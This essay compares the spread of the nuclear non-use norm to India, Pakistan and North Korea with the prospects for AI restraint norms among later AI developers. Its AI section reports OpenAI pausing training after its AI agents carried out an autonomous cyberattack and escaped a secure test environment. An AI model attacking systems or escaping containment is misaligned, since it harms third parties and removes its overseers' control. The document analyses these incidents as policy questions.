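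| May 2025 | India damaged air bases but took no territory | Reports of an NCA meeting that never took place | Pakistan softened its language after India attacked | A former Indian officer relied on it | Late, then strong |
| North Korea since 2006 | No war on its territory | Laws allowing first use; threats; rehearsed strikes | It calls itself "responsible" | Strong reason for it | Sanctions, but no mediator |

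No government in the table came close to losing a war that threatened the state's survival. Pakistan's worst defeat in these cases was the loss of mountaintops it officially denied holding. T. V. Paul expects the norm to fail when a state is about to perish, whereas the taboo Nina Tannenwald describes forbids first use even then. No crisis has reached the point where the two accounts would predict different behaviour.

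Fear of retaliation could explain non-use in every case in the table. The evidence of moral or reputational concern is thinner and consists mostly of public statements. The only private document is Malik's letter, which he wrote for an army that had little reason to want nuclear weapons used.

American pressure varied the most. In 2019 and 2025 the United States held back at first, yet Pakistan's nuclear signals were milder than in 2002, when American diplomats were involved from the start. This suggests that American pressure was not the only restraint on Pakistan, but low stakes could explain the milder signals as easily as a norm of non-use could.

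The three states differ most in their declared policies, and the relative strength of their armies predicts those policies fairly well. India has a stronger army than Pakistan and pledged no first use (NFU), while Pakistan and North Korea face stronger enemies and kept the option of first use. The Soviet Union made the pledge in 1982, when its army looked stronger than NATO's, and Russia dropped it in 1993, when its army no longer looked stronger. But China made the pledge in 1964, when it was much weaker than the United States, and India's pledge also covers China, whose forces are stronger than India's. Military convenience alone doesn't explain those two cases, though India risks less by making the pledge to a country that has also made it.

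### Three ways a norm could spread

A state that acquired nuclear weapons late might adopt the norm of non-use because it wants recognition as a responsible power, because stronger states press it during crises, or because its own people come to believe in the norm.

The wish for recognition fits India best as a reason for restraint. On 6 June 1998 the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests in Resolution 1172 and called on both countries to halt their nuclear programmes. The United States imposed economic sanctions on both. These measures targeted the spread of nuclear weapons, not their use, but Tannenwald argues in her Stimson Center essay that the measures reinforced Indian leaders' sense that they had to show restraint. In 1999 India and Pakistan agreed to respect a moratorium on tests.

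Indian policy circles had agreed on an NFU pledge years before the 1998 tests, so the idea cannot have come from the sanctions. They may have expected that other countries would accept an Indian bomb more readily if it came with a pledge. If so, the plan worked, since India obtained its civil nuclear agreement with the United States in 2008 and joined Obama's statement on the norm of non-use in 2010. But Washington also wanted India as a partner against China. Another government could reasonably conclude from the agreement that strategic value matters more than restraint.

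If the hope of recognition was restraining India, the restraint should have loosened once India had much of what it wanted, and there are some signs that it did. India boycotted a United Nations campaign on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013–14, and later the negotiations for the 2017 treaty that bans them. The other nuclear-armed states also joined the boycott, so India was behaving like the powers whose acceptance it had sought. Modi's boasts and his defence minister's doubts about the no-first-use pledge came in 2019.

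Recognition has worked less well with Pakistan. The 2008 agreement irritated its leaders, who had no such deal, and Tannenwald connects this to the steady growth of Pakistan's arsenal. In a 2021 reply to Tannenwald in South Asian Voices, Sannia Abdullah doubts that Pakistan even wants to look restrained. Its deterrence depends on being visibly ready to use nuclear weapons first, and its officials dispute the Western vocabulary of "normal" and "responsible" states. But in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Moeed Yusuf and Rizwan Zeb argue that the 2008 crisis would have reminded Pakistani decision-makers how much their country's poor reputation limited its scope for nuclear brinkmanship. Both claims may be true, because concern for reputation can change what officials say during a crisis without changing the doctrine or the weapons.

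North Korea has almost nothing to gain by seeking recognition as a nuclear power through restraint. The United States, South Korea and Japan call for its complete denuclearisation, so they would not accept it as a nuclear power even if it pledged no first use. They have a good reason to refuse, since recognition might encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons, but refusing means they cannot offer recognition in exchange for limits on nuclear use.

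Pakistan has come under more pressure during crises than India or North Korea. Rizwana Abbasi, writing in South Asian Voices in 2016, credits American mediation with preserving the taboo in South Asia. She counts four episodes of mediation, beginning with a crisis over Indian military exercises in 1986–87, before either India or Pakistan had openly tested a weapon. She thinks that if the two states had not been nuclear-armed, the United States might not have intervened and India might not have accepted its help.

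This kind of pressure can stop a crisis without changing anyone's mind, and it rewards catalytic threats, which are meant to draw in outside powers. General Khalid Kidwai, quoted by Abdullah, has said that full-spectrum deterrence "brings the international community rushing into South Asia". He was presenting foreign alarm as an achievement of Pakistan's policy. The United States has put pressure on India too, but mostly over conventional attacks. North Korea has no equivalent mediator, because the United States, which mediates in South Asia, is the enemy it threatens.

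Of the three countries, India has the most deeply rooted domestic conviction against nuclear weapons. Jawaharlal Nehru, its first prime minister, called the bomb a "symbol of evil". His daughter Indira Gandhi authorised the 1974 test but appears to have had second thoughts, and her successor, Morarji Desai, declared that India would neither test again nor make nuclear weapons. These beliefs delayed an Indian arsenal but did not prevent one. They mainly concerned having the bomb, but a leader who thinks it evil to own one would presumably think it worse to use it. It is much less clear that India's present leaders share these beliefs.

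Pakistan had no comparable tradition. Its prime minister in the 1970s, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, praised the nuclear programme in public, and Tannenwald quotes a study that found fear of defeat by India would "overwhelm any moral considerations". She also suggests that religion might inhibit Pakistan, because India has more Muslims than Pakistan does and a nuclear attack would kill many of them. That might make a Pakistani general hesitate to destroy Delhi, but it would matter much less in a decision to fire a short-range nuclear missile at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil.

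Even if most of a society believed that nuclear first use is wrong, that belief could have no effect if the person in charge did not share it. The introduction to *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, a collection of essays on the domestic politics of nuclear states, stresses the role of the individuals who have authority over the weapons and of the bureaucracies around them. In North Korea one man has that authority, and no public evidence suggests that he thinks first use is wrong.

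### Kapur's comparison and Tannenwald's reply

Malley, Kapur and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Nuclear Taboo and Non-Western Regional Powers* that most research on the taboo concerns Western states during the Cold War. In his contribution to that project, Paul Kapur compares India with the superpowers and concludes that India will respect the taboo "in roughly the same manner, and to the same degree".

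Kapur bases his argument on the conduct of the superpowers, which threatened nuclear war, built tactical weapons and planned for first use, but did not fire a nuclear weapon at anyone after 1945. Scholars still called this a taboo. Kapur reasons that if such conduct was compatible with the taboo then, it must also be when India does the same. India could even drop its NFU pledge and be no worse than the United States was. He concludes that if the taboo weakens, India is unlikely to be the cause.

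Tannenwald agrees that India's conduct may be no worse than the superpowers' was. But she objects that a norm's strength at one time depends on what states did before, so the direction of a state's change matters as well as its current position. Unlike the superpowers, India wrote the taboo into its doctrine. If abandoning that position for more aggressive weapons and plans is not evidence of a weaker taboo, she writes, "it is hard to know what would constitute such evidence". Similarly, a country that abolished the death penalty and then restored it would be no harsher than one that had always kept it, but the reversal would still be a setback for opponents of the death penalty.

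Kapur and Tannenwald partly answer different questions. Kapur asks whether India meets the old standard, while Tannenwald asks whether India is lowering a higher standard it set for itself. Her question is more useful for judging whether the norm is getting stronger or weaker. But her answer depends on how far India has actually moved from that higher standard, and its official doctrine has not changed since 2003.

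Kapur's comparison also leaves open whether India would refrain from using nuclear weapons against an opponent without them, as the United States did in Vietnam and Iraq. Nobody knows, because India has fought no such war since it tested its own.

Scholars in the region disagree with both of them. Sethi, in *The Nuclear Taboo & South Asia*, argues that the taboo's influence there "remains unchanged". She writes that India openly values the taboo, and that Pakistan values it too but cannot fully endorse it because of its nuclear strategy. She thinks the taboo is at risk everywhere, not only in South Asia. Verma (2026), in *Emerging Nuclear Dynamics in West Asia*, cites North Korea's open talk of pre-emptive nuclear use as one sign that restraint has become fragile.

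Sethi's view of Pakistan is hard to test, because Pakistan has a motive to hide any respect for the taboo. Such respect would show only if Pakistan had a strong military reason to use a nuclear weapon and declined.

Abdullah is much more pessimistic. She distinguishes restraint, or holding back because it is sensible, from a taboo, or holding back because the act is offensive. She thinks India and Pakistan have shown only restraint, and only for now, because nuclear weapons have not yet offered them enough military advantage. She rejects Tannenwald's suggestion that Balakot moved Pakistan closer to the taboo, arguing that leaders mention the taboo far less often than they make threats and that both countries are moving away from it.

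Abdullah also argues that Pakistan could justify nuclear use in self-defence ethically and legally, even though it would break the taboo. If India kept dismissing Pakistan's warnings as a bluff, Pakistan might explode a weapon in the desert or at sea to show that it was serious. Such an explosion might kill nobody, but it would still be first use because it would be meant to influence a conflict. Abdullah speaks for herself, not for Pakistan's army. Still, she is an expert on the taboo and was willing to publicly defend breaking it. Few people would do the same for cannibalism, which Paul gives as an example of a real taboo.

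If she is right that military usefulness is what matters, Pakistan's restraint should weaken as its battlefield weapons improve and India's attacks grow. Harry Hannah, in another reply to Tannenwald in South Asian Voices, adds that Pakistan's tactical weapons, its answer to Cold Start, have led some in India to question its no-first-use pledge. Each country's preparations thus gave the other a reason to loosen its limits, so contact between rivals can weaken a norm as well as spread it.

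### Whether new nuclear states behave like old ones

An older dispute between two American political scientists, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, underlies these disagreements. Waltz argued in a 1981 paper that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more peaceful. Sagan disagreed, and the two set out their positions in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, first published in 1995.

Waltz argues that leaders do not have to be wise, humane or well informed to see the danger of attacking a nuclear state. Before a conventional war, a leader can misjudge the enemy and still hope to win with acceptable losses. Against a nuclear state, he must consider whether even a few enemy warheads will survive his attack and destroy his cities. Waltz therefore expects new nuclear states to behave much like old ones, whatever their culture or form of government.

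Sagan replied that organisations, not single rational leaders, handle nuclear weapons. Military officers may favour preventive war more than civilians. They may also fail to protect their weapons against a surprise attack, which tempts the enemy to strike first. Complicated systems also have accidents. Sagan did not think the United States was immune, and his earlier research had described many close calls with American weapons. But he expected some new nuclear states to be at greater risk because civilians there had less control over the armed forces.

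India and Pakistan kept their wars small and neither used a nuclear weapon, which fits Waltz's argument. The way they reached those outcomes fits Sagan's better, since a few Pakistani generals planned the Kargil operation and briefed their prime minister only when it was under way.

During the Mumbai crisis, Yusuf and Zeb write, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call on 28 November 2008 from a man who said he was India's foreign minister and threatened an imminent attack. The caller was an al-Qaeda prisoner in a Pakistani jail. Pakistan's military took extra measures to prepare for an Indian attack, and it took hours for the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, to confirm that the call was a hoax. Zardari had spoken more plainly against nuclear weapons than any other Pakistani leader, but his beliefs did not protect him from false information.

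Neither Waltz's argument nor Sagan's depends on the taboo. If Waltz is right, the norm adds little, and it hardly matters that India, Pakistan and North Korea came late to the tradition, because states don't need experience to fear nuclear retaliation. If Sagan is right, a prime minister's conviction is not enough. Restraint must also govern how soldiers store, move and guard the weapons, as in Pakistan's rule that three people must agree to any procedure. North Korea's law does the opposite by ordering an automatic strike when the command system is in danger.

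### What six crises can prove

Yusuf and Zeb call the May 2025 conflict the sixth militarised crisis between India and Pakistan since 1998. A simple calculation shows that six crises without nuclear use establish little.

Suppose each crisis carries the same chance, *p*, of nuclear use, and the result of one does not affect another. The chance that all *n* crises end without nuclear use is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound, we look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

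(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For six crises, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39 percent. This is an upper bound on the risk per crisis, not an estimate of it. The record is hard to reconcile with a higher risk, but it cannot rule out a lower one at this level of confidence. If the risk were 10 percent per crisis, which most people would find terrifying, India and Pakistan would still have had a 53 percent chance of getting through all six.

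The result also depends on which events count as crises. Yusuf and Zeb themselves write that Pakistan's denial of the 2016 raid kept the situation from becoming a crisis.

| Crises counted | Number | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 only, the one with damaging strikes on air bases | 1 | 95% |
| All except 2008 and 2016 | 4 | 53% |
| All except 2016 | 5 | 45% |
| All since 1998 | 6 | 39% |
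| All since 1998, plus those of 1986–87 and 1990–91 | 8 | 31% |

The bound would fall below 5 percent only after 59 crises without nuclear use. North Korea has fought no comparable war since testing a nuclear weapon, so *n* is zero and the formula gives no bound.

Both assumptions behind the calculation are doubtful. The crises are not independent, because leaders remember earlier ones. The stand-off of 2001–02 frightened both governments into a peace process, which lowered the danger for a while. India's confidence after Balakot probably raised the danger by encouraging the government to strike harder in 2025.

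The crises also differ from one another. In 2008 the two armies did not fight, and in 2025 they fired missiles at each other's bases. The absence of nuclear use in all six crises is not enough to show whether the risk of it has risen or fallen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk was 1 percent in each of the first two crises and then 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent. The chance of getting through all six without nuclear use would still have been about 66 percent, and the next crisis might be more dangerous than any before it. The risk could also have fallen, if the two governments had become better at controlling escalation.

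A lower bound would not show that the norm was working, because fear of retaliation could explain even six hundred peaceful outcomes. Musharraf gave that fear as his reason for deciding against nuclear use in 2002.

### The older powers in 2026

A state that acquired nuclear weapons late and restrains itself to earn other states' approval will look at what those states do. India made this point in a 1999 draft doctrine, criticising the major nuclear powers for keeping the option of first use even against countries without nuclear weapons.

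New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Woolf writes that the two countries now have no legally binding restrictions on those forces and are not negotiating new ones. The treaty limited how many weapons they deployed but didn't restrict when they could use them, so its end did not directly weaken the taboo. But Tannenwald thinks arms control was the main way the taboo strengthened deterrence between the superpowers, because it taught both sides to treat the weapons as a last resort. Woolf wants the nuclear powers to start by reissuing earlier statements about the dangers of nuclear competition. This would demand little of them, and its effect would depend on what they built and planned afterwards.

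American planning bears more directly on the norm. On 5 August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, previewed a review of nuclear strategy and said he wanted "rationally employable, limited options". Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, thinks this probably means more types of tactical nuclear weapons. Colby complained that existing plans could leave a president to choose between doing nothing and causing a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute. Pakistan built the Nasr missile and NATO built its battlefield weapons for much the same reason.

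Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American strategic forces, described the aim as "deterrence first and foremost". He argued that a wider range of weapons would make an enemy less willing to use its own, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Colby told Congress in September that the options were for "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency", according to testimony published in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026). By that description, the weapons would be used in response to an enemy's nuclear use, and the taboo does not forbid such a response.

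First use is still possible. The declared policy, which Colby and Correll said would not change, already allowed it. The official reviews of 2018 and 2022 both reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, after a strategic attack with non-nuclear weapons. A 2022 report that Colby co-wrote recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry. Such strikes would break the tradition if China had invaded Taiwan with conventional forces alone.

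Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) notes that the review reportedly gives less weight to destroying enemy nuclear forces before they can retaliate. That could help avoid an arms race with Russia and China and might make them less afraid of a disarming strike. But the association also asks whether the United States will rely more on threats to start a limited nuclear war.

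Russia and China do this too. A text in a document collection published by NIPP (2026), an American defence research institute, describes Russian doctrine as using nuclear weapons "for regional coercion" and China as acquiring a wider range of nuclear options. American officials justify their own plans partly by pointing to Russia's and China's, much as Pakistan points to India's.

Some Americans still defend the norm. On 24 November 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, urged the defence secretary to drop the plans and called tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction", according to *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026). Correll insists that the weapons are for deterrence, which also suggests that he expects people to object to their use. But the senators belong to the opposition, and the Senate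 Armed Services Committee's draft of the year's main defence bill recommends new tactical weapons.

In 2002 Colin Powell told Musharraf that he "can't possibly use nuclear weapons". The argument was never entirely consistent, because the United States had its own plans for nuclear use at the time. An American secretary of state would find it harder to make that argument to a Pakistani general, or to Kim, after the Pentagon had publicly asked for nuclear options that a president could rationally use in a regional war.

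## Whether AI restraint norms could reach later developers

The tradition of non-use holds only while every nuclear-armed state keeps to it. Any one of the nine could end it at any time, however long the other eight had held back. Limits on dangerous AI have the same weakness, even if AI is otherwise unlike a bomb. Suppose the first company to build a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon keeps it locked away, and a second company builds an equal model eight months later and sells it without safeguards. The first company's restraint has then delayed the danger by eight months.

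Matthijs Maas drew lessons from nuclear weapons for military AI in a 2019 article in *Contemporary Security Policy*. He argued that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised groups of experts can help create them. He also expected military AI to keep having accidents, which a norm about deliberate choices does little to prevent.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands are hard to enforce, and they would rather build defences that work whoever has the technology. If they are right, it matters less whether later developers accept the first developers' limits. Their advice works better for hacking tools, which defenders can patch against, than for a system that its own developer cannot control.

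### How far the pledges have spread

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a frontier safety policy in September 2023. Such a policy lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a company must have before it trains or releases a model with them. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies promised to publish such policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks within set limits. They included China's Zhipu AI and firms from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance.

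The language of restraint reached Chinese developers within about fifteen months, but developers' conduct lagged well behind it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, graded seven companies on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, while Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute is not neutral, but some lapses are easy to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its safety documentation, and described the early version as experimental. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety policy.

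Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A single later developer that neglected safeguards could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its own.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the signatories, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even if the companies keep every promise, the accord is a weak restraint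 because it encourages them to press ahead.

Outside inspection is the clearest case of one company's practice spreading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company committed on its own to give evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and that the White House accord then recommended similar steps. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four outside assessors. Inspectors can show whether a company keeps its limits, but admitting them does not require the company to build anything more slowly.

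### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

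No rival had publicly matched the delay by 2 December. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". At a staff meeting in September, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called that month's agreement among the major companies rare, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

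OpenAI paused its training twice in 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) covers the first pause, and Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) covers the second.

| When | Company | What it did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training | An autonomous cyberattack by its AI agents |
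| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training again | Its agents escaped a secure test environment |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI stopped because its own systems had just done something alarming, and a company might stop for that reason without any norm. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a norm, since Amodei says no incident forced it. But outsiders cannot easily confirm that the delay was real because, as with nuclear non-use, they see only that something did not happen. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

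The delay may also have gained little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. Weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would equal 92 weeks of progress at the old speed.

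Lifland expects more from Anthropic's less publicised decision to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making future models more capable. Lifland's modelling suggests that if Anthropic kept this up through the period of fastest progress, AI that matches the best human AI researchers would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

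### Spreading restraint by example

Amodei calls his theory of how responsible practices spread the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The norm works through reputation and does not require rival executives to believe in it.

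Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that applicants may praise a practice only to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws other companies into a faster race by trying to stay at the front of the field so that they will follow its example. Amodei accepts that this tension is real but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

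The theory also works best among companies that compete for the same staff and customers. A developer in Hangzhou that rarely loses a recruit to Anthropic has little reason to copy it. Competitive pressure may therefore be weakest on the later developers that most need to accept the norm.

### Where a violation begins

A nuclear explosion in war is a single event that the whole world would recognise, so a government cannot drift into first use. But an AI company can abandon restraint gradually by giving a model a little more autonomy each month, and much of this happens inside the company, where nobody else sees it.

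In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a range of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. At one extreme, models write code for filtering data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other, a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. He proposes to draw a line between the two with a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve later ones. But a later developer could reasonably ask why the wait should not be 30 days. The nuclear taboo avoids this kind of dispute because it permits no use at all.

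Gradual deployment helps a norm because a company can break an AI safety rule, cause limited harm and then change its conduct, as OpenAI did when it paused training. A state that breaks the tradition of nuclear non-use has no such second chance. AI developers can learn from failures if the early ones are small and somebody reports them.

### What a developer risks

Fear of retaliation could explain why India and Pakistan have not used nuclear weapons, even if the norm had no effect on them. AI developers have no equivalent fear, because the victim of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used and cannot retaliate in kind against the model's developer. A norm for AI would therefore have to restrain developers with less help from deterrence.

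Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest a substitute in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. But while a government can retaliate after a nuclear attack, it would have to sabotage a dangerous AI project before the project succeeded, relying on uncertain intelligence about work inside a building. Such sabotage is closer to a disarming strike than to deterrence, and it could start the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

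An AI developer also gives up more through restraint, because a model that nobody may use earns no money. India gave up fairly little with its no-first-use pledge, since nuclear weapons deter even when nobody fires them. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay, as its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But one day's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks is poor evidence about the cost of a longer pause.

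A norm of AI restraint has one advantage over the norm of nuclear non-use. A developer that loses control of its own system would be among the victims, so it has a selfish reason to hold back even without an enemy to fear. That reason would restrain a later developer only if that developer believes the danger is real.

### Months instead of decades

The tradition of non-use was already decades old when India and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons. AI developers follow each other much faster, so a practice has little time to become a habit before the next developer arrives. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to twelve months.

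A short lead also limits how long the leader can hold back without losing it. If Chinese developers did not slow down, four delays like Anthropic's would use up a six-month lead, and eight would use up a twelve-month lead. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's restraint therefore depends on staying ahead, much as Pakistan's nuclear restraint depends on the country's survival.

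Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to seek an international agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei is more hopeful about what careful development and domestic law can achieve. The two disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. If Lifland is right, a norm that binds only American developers cannot be enough.

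The short gap may help. India armed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Chinese AI companies signed safety commitments while the rules were still new, and they could still help write them. But Amodei also wants to keep American export controls in place. T. V. Paul described the nuclear tradition as serving the interests of the states that already had the bomb, and a Chinese developer could easily see American calls for caution the same way.

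### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may copy them, so the company may be unable to withdraw the model the way a government can dismantle a nuclear warhead. Anyone with modest skill can also train away many of the safeguards. Publishing a dangerous model would give it to people who had never pledged restraint, whereas a first nuclear strike would break the norm of non-use without giving anyone else a bomb.

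The least restrained developer is unusually important because one latecomer can sharply lower the chance that every developer holds back. If ten companies could each build a dangerous model, and each had a 90 percent chance of keeping its weights private, the chance that all ten would do so would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Adding an eleventh company with a 50 percent chance would halve that to about 17 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the companies' decisions as independent, though they would influence each other.

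Publishing weights is also the decision in AI that most resembles nuclear use, because it happens on a particular day, in public, and nobody can reverse it. A norm against publishing the weights of models above some level of danger would be easier to define and police than a norm about how fast to do research, although companies would still have to agree on the level. It would most restrict developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have won much of their following by publishing weights.

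### No power outside the race

In 2002 Colin Powell could telephone Pervez Musharraf on behalf of a stronger state that was not a party to Pakistan's dispute with India. No stronger outside state could do the same with Washington and Beijing over AI. The United States is home to the leading AI companies and is China's main rival, so its position resembles the one it has towards North Korea, where it is also a party to the dispute.

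The two governments can still talk directly. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Washington and Moscow got their hotline only 18 years after Hiroshima. A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not require either side to limit what it builds.

Unlike nuclear states, AI companies are subject to governments that can punish them. Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that would also cover their rivals, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes growing calls in Washington for new restrictions. A law could bind the next American developer whether or not its founders believed in restraint, and the Chinese government could do the same to its own companies. The two governments would then have to trust each other, which is still hard but a smaller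 task than persuading every future developer.
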